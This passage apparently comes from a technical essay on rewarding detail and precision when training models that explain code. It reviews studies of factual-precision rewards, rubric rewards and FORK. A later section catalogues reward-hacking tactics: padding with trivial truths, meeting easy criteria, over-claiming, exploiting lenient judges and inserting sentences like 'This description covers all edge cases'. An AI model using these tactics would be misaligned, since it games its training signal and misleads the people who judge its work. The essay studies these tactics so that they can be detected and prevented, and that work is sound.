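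The added facts were not necessarily useful. When precision was the only reward, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to less relevant facts. Adding a small reward for detail raised both precision and the number of true claims, but GPT-4o then preferred the model's answers only 36.9% of the time. They found general statements that were correct but less relevant. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model answered that he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law.

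This small reward for detail may not fully explain the difference between the two models. Going from 30.0 to 38.3 true claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward at λ = 0.01, much less than the accompanying gain in precision. Some of the difference could also be due to chance.

#### Relevance and its limits

The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model, so their best-known results involve no explicit reward for detail. Direct preference optimization, which trained the same model on pairs of better and worse answers, gave almost the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of 37.8%, so precision alone is a poor measure of whether an answer is useful.

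Increasing the detail reward tenfold produced 88% more true claims than the original model, but the win rate fell to 45.7%, even with the relevance term in place. Unsupported claims also rose, from 12.8 to 17.0. The detail reward lowers the confidence needed to make adding a claim worthwhile. In the earlier example of 30 true claims out of 40, this threshold is 73% with precision alone and 65% with λ = 0.1.

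Language models made all these judgements, with no human evaluation, and the answers concern general knowledge rather than code. For code, the results suggest that rewarding the share of true claims might produce long explanations full of safe remarks instead of short, vague ones. An explainer could describe `f` correctly and then add that Python lists keep their order and that functions can take several arguments. VeriScore would count both remarks as true claims, and a reward for detail would increase with each one. A rejection score would not increase, because neither remark rules out a wrong output of `f`. Code has an advantage over biographies here, because a verifier can generate wrong outputs by running programs.

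### Combining coverage with necessity

Another way to reward detail is to list what a good answer should contain. In *rubric-based* reinforcement learning, a language model checks an answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Most criteria are met by including something, so the reward mainly measures coverage.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that training against a rubric can make answers worse even with a strong verifier. On medical and scientific questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who compared the answers without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

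Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add a penalty for unnecessary and incorrect sentences. Their reward, FORK, starts from ordinary coverage, which they call recall:

$$\text{Rec} = \frac{\text{weight of the criteria the answer meets}}{\text{total weight of the criteria}}$$

A language model then splits the answer into units of about one sentence and decides which units help to meet each criterion. Every criterion the answer meets has one point of credit, divided equally among the units that address it. A unit is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold $\tau$, which a language model sets for each answer. Another check decides whether the unit is correct. Precision is the share of units that pass both tests:

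$$\text{Prec} = \frac{\text{units that are both necessary and correct}}{\text{all units}}$$

The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{Prec}\cdot\text{Rec}}{\beta^2\,\text{Prec}+\text{Rec}}$$

With β = 1 this is the ordinary harmonic mean, and a higher β gives recall more weight.

#### An example with `f`

Suppose the criteria for `f` are that it removes duplicates, keeps the order of first appearance, returns the last `k` elements, and returns everything at `k` = 0. An explanation has six correct sentences:

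| Sentence | Credit |
|---|---|
| States that `f` removes duplicates and keeps the order of first appearance | 1.5 |
| States that it returns the last `k` elements | 1 |
| States what happens at `k` = 0 | 1 |
| Repeats that there are no duplicates | 0.5 |
| States that `xs` is a list | 0 |
| States that Python lists keep their order | 0 |

Two sentences share the point for the criterion about duplicates, so the repetition gets half. If τ is 0.6, three of the six sentences are necessary. Recall is 1, precision is 0.5 and the reward is 0.67. Deleting the last three sentences would raise the reward to 1. A reward for coverage alone would be 1 with or without them.

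This works only if the list of criteria is complete. If nobody had listed `k` = 0, the sentence about it would get no credit and would lower precision just as "`xs` is a list" does. The explainer would score higher by omitting the fact readers are most likely to get wrong. Wrong outputs from a program's edge cases could help a designer find missing criteria.

#### Results

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on medical and scientific questions. They used GPT-5.4 to judge the results. The table shows the medical results, with the win rate again measured against the original model.

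| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with criteria for necessity and correctness added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| A judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Coverage training almost quadrupled the length of the answers. In one example, the model answered a question about coughs, ended with "Stay well!", and then answered it again in more detail, several times. FORK kept most of the gain in recall with answers less than half as long. The paper's abstract compares FORK's 68.0% win rate with the 10.6% of a method that adds new criteria during training, while plain coverage had a win rate of 3.1%.

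Adding "be necessary" and "be correct" to the criteria hardly helped, probably because the model could make up for failing them by meeting others. The gains from FORK were smaller on scientific questions. With β = 1.25, FORK's win rate was 61.5%, compared with 38.6% for coverage.

Ryu and colleagues also compared ways of combining precision and recall, which bears directly on the choice of formula.

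| Combination used in training | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 26.2% | 55.3% |
| Harmonic mean (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% |
| β = 1.25 | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| β = 2 | 35.5% | 43.6% |

They attribute the low recall under the average to compensation, since a model can offset missing content with higher precision. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on the average scored lower even on that average (40.8%) than the model trained on the harmonic mean (42.9%). Raising β to 2 also lowered precision without raising recall. The experiment favours the harmonic mean but doesn't settle the matter, because a different model gave the scores during training and chance may have contributed.

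The weakest part of FORK is deciding what is necessary. Scores from the model that graded answers during training correlated with those of stronger models at 0.72 on whether an answer met a criterion, 0.70 on correctness and 0.53 on necessity. Removing the 40% of sentences judged least necessary barely reduced recall, so they contributed little to meeting the listed criteria. They could still have contained something useful that the criteria didn't mention.

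### How explainers can game a reward for detail

#### Trivial and repeated facts

Trivial truths can raise a precision score. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write short biographies full of obvious statements, such as that a professional footballer is part of a squad. These biographies had a factual precision of 83.0%, compared with 54.0% for the model's normal ones. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2% after the same training.

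Core removes this advantage by filtering the claims before anyone checks them. It drops claims that repeat one another, and those that follow from statements true of any subject, such as "this person exists". It weights the others by how surprising they are:

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid \text{statements true of any subject})$$

The weights determine which claims to keep when several overlap. With the filter, the uninformative biographies scored 36.2%, compared with 49.6% for the normal ones, and GPT-2's score fell to 0.7%.

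The equivalent for code would be to drop anything a reader could infer from a function's signature. "Takes a list and a number" would earn nothing, while "removes duplicates" would count unless the function's name already revealed it. The filter would also remove the advantage of listing alternatives. An answer that says both "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails" would have a precision of 50% if the claims were scored separately, but Core gives it a score of 0.

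#### Meeting the easy criteria

When a reward adds up scores on several criteria, an explainer can make up for failing a difficult one by meeting several easy ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weighted sum of criteria. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on criteria written by doctors and kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One of those criteria, for example, was whether the answer clearly stated that the patient needed emergency care. One trained model first mentioned calling an ambulance more than 2,000 characters into its answer. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't restore their quality, so length limits wouldn't have been enough.

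The remedy is to multiply the scores within each group of related criteria, so that the group counts only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose three facts about `f` form a group, and the explainer has a 90% chance of stating each of the first two correctly but only a 20% chance for the third, which concerns `k` = 0. If the chances are independent, the group's expected credit is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Each percentage point of improvement on the `k` = 0 fact adds 0.0081, compared with 0.0018 for either of the others. With an equally weighted sum, the same improvement on any of the three would add 0.0033.

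Grouping the criteria and naming conditions that void a group's credit raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Credit still adds up across groups, so the model can neglect a difficult group.

#### Claiming more than the code supports

An explainer can also exclude more wrong outputs by making a claim too strong. "Returns exactly `k` elements" rules out every output of the wrong length, but it is false when `xs` has fewer than `k` distinct elements. If the correctness tests never use a large `k`, the explainer gets the extra credit without a penalty. The correctness tests therefore need to cover at least the same range of inputs as the informativeness tests.

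A lenient judge may also give credit for details an explanation doesn't contain. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the training verifier accepted an answer and three stronger models all disagreed. In 36.0% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion, and in 34.6% the verifier inferred something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the right claim. Such a judge might accept "handles special values of `k`" as a description of what happens when `k` is 0. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier on medical questions, the share of newly accepted criteria that the stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, but with a stronger verifier it stayed between 15% and 21%.

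### What to measure during training

A designer can look for some of these problems before training by editing explanations and scoring them again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes such a test on 300 medical cases. Naming a medically relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. For `f`, deleting the clause about `k` = 0 from A should lower the reward noticeably, and adding "Python lists keep their order" should not raise it.

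*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) runs a similar test by appending phrases without factual content to summaries, such as "The summary entails information in the document." An explainer might learn to write "This description covers all edge cases", so a designer should check that such a sentence doesn't increase the reward.

Once training starts, the reward can't show whether the explainer is gaming it. In the medical experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising, but results on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. Five measures would help to detect the problems in code explanations:

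- **Claims per explanation.** The designer should count true and false claims separately, since Chen and colleagues' results show that the total can hide a change in either.
- **Untestable claims.** Some are useful statements of purpose, so a rise from the starting level matters more than the level itself.
- **Wrong behaviours excluded.** This is the completeness score that Huang and colleagues use, but on programs and wrong outputs that play no part in the reward. The designer also needs the share of true outputs excluded.
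- **Length relative to the code.** A is almost twice as long as the body of `f`, so a good explanation of a short function can be longer than the function. A change over time for the same programs is more revealing than a fixed limit.
- **Readers' success at predicting outputs.** People read the explanation without the code and predict the results for hidden inputs, including edge cases. A model can do this more often and more cheaply, but it may fill in details that people wouldn't.

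Each measure is ambiguous alone. Fewer claims may mean that the explainer has become vague, or that it has stopped repeating itself. Combinations are easier to interpret:

| Change during training | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Fewer claims, and fewer wrong behaviours excluded | Vagueness |
| More untestable claims, and worse predictions by readers | Hedging or blurred claims |
| More claims and greater length, with no more wrong behaviours excluded | Padding with trivial facts |
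| More wrong behaviours excluded, but also more true outputs | Over-claiming |
| Length grows with every line of code, while many wrong behaviours remain excluded | Line-by-line paraphrase |
| Better predictions by a model, but not by people | Details that only the model can fill in |

Readers who know how Python slices work would still predict correctly from either A or D, so their predictions wouldn't distinguish the two. Timing the readers might, because D takes longer to work out. Human tests are too slow to run at every training step, but testing a small sample at regular intervals would show whether the faster measures still agree with what people understand. If they stop agreeing, the designer can return to an earlier version of the explainer and correct the reward before continuing.
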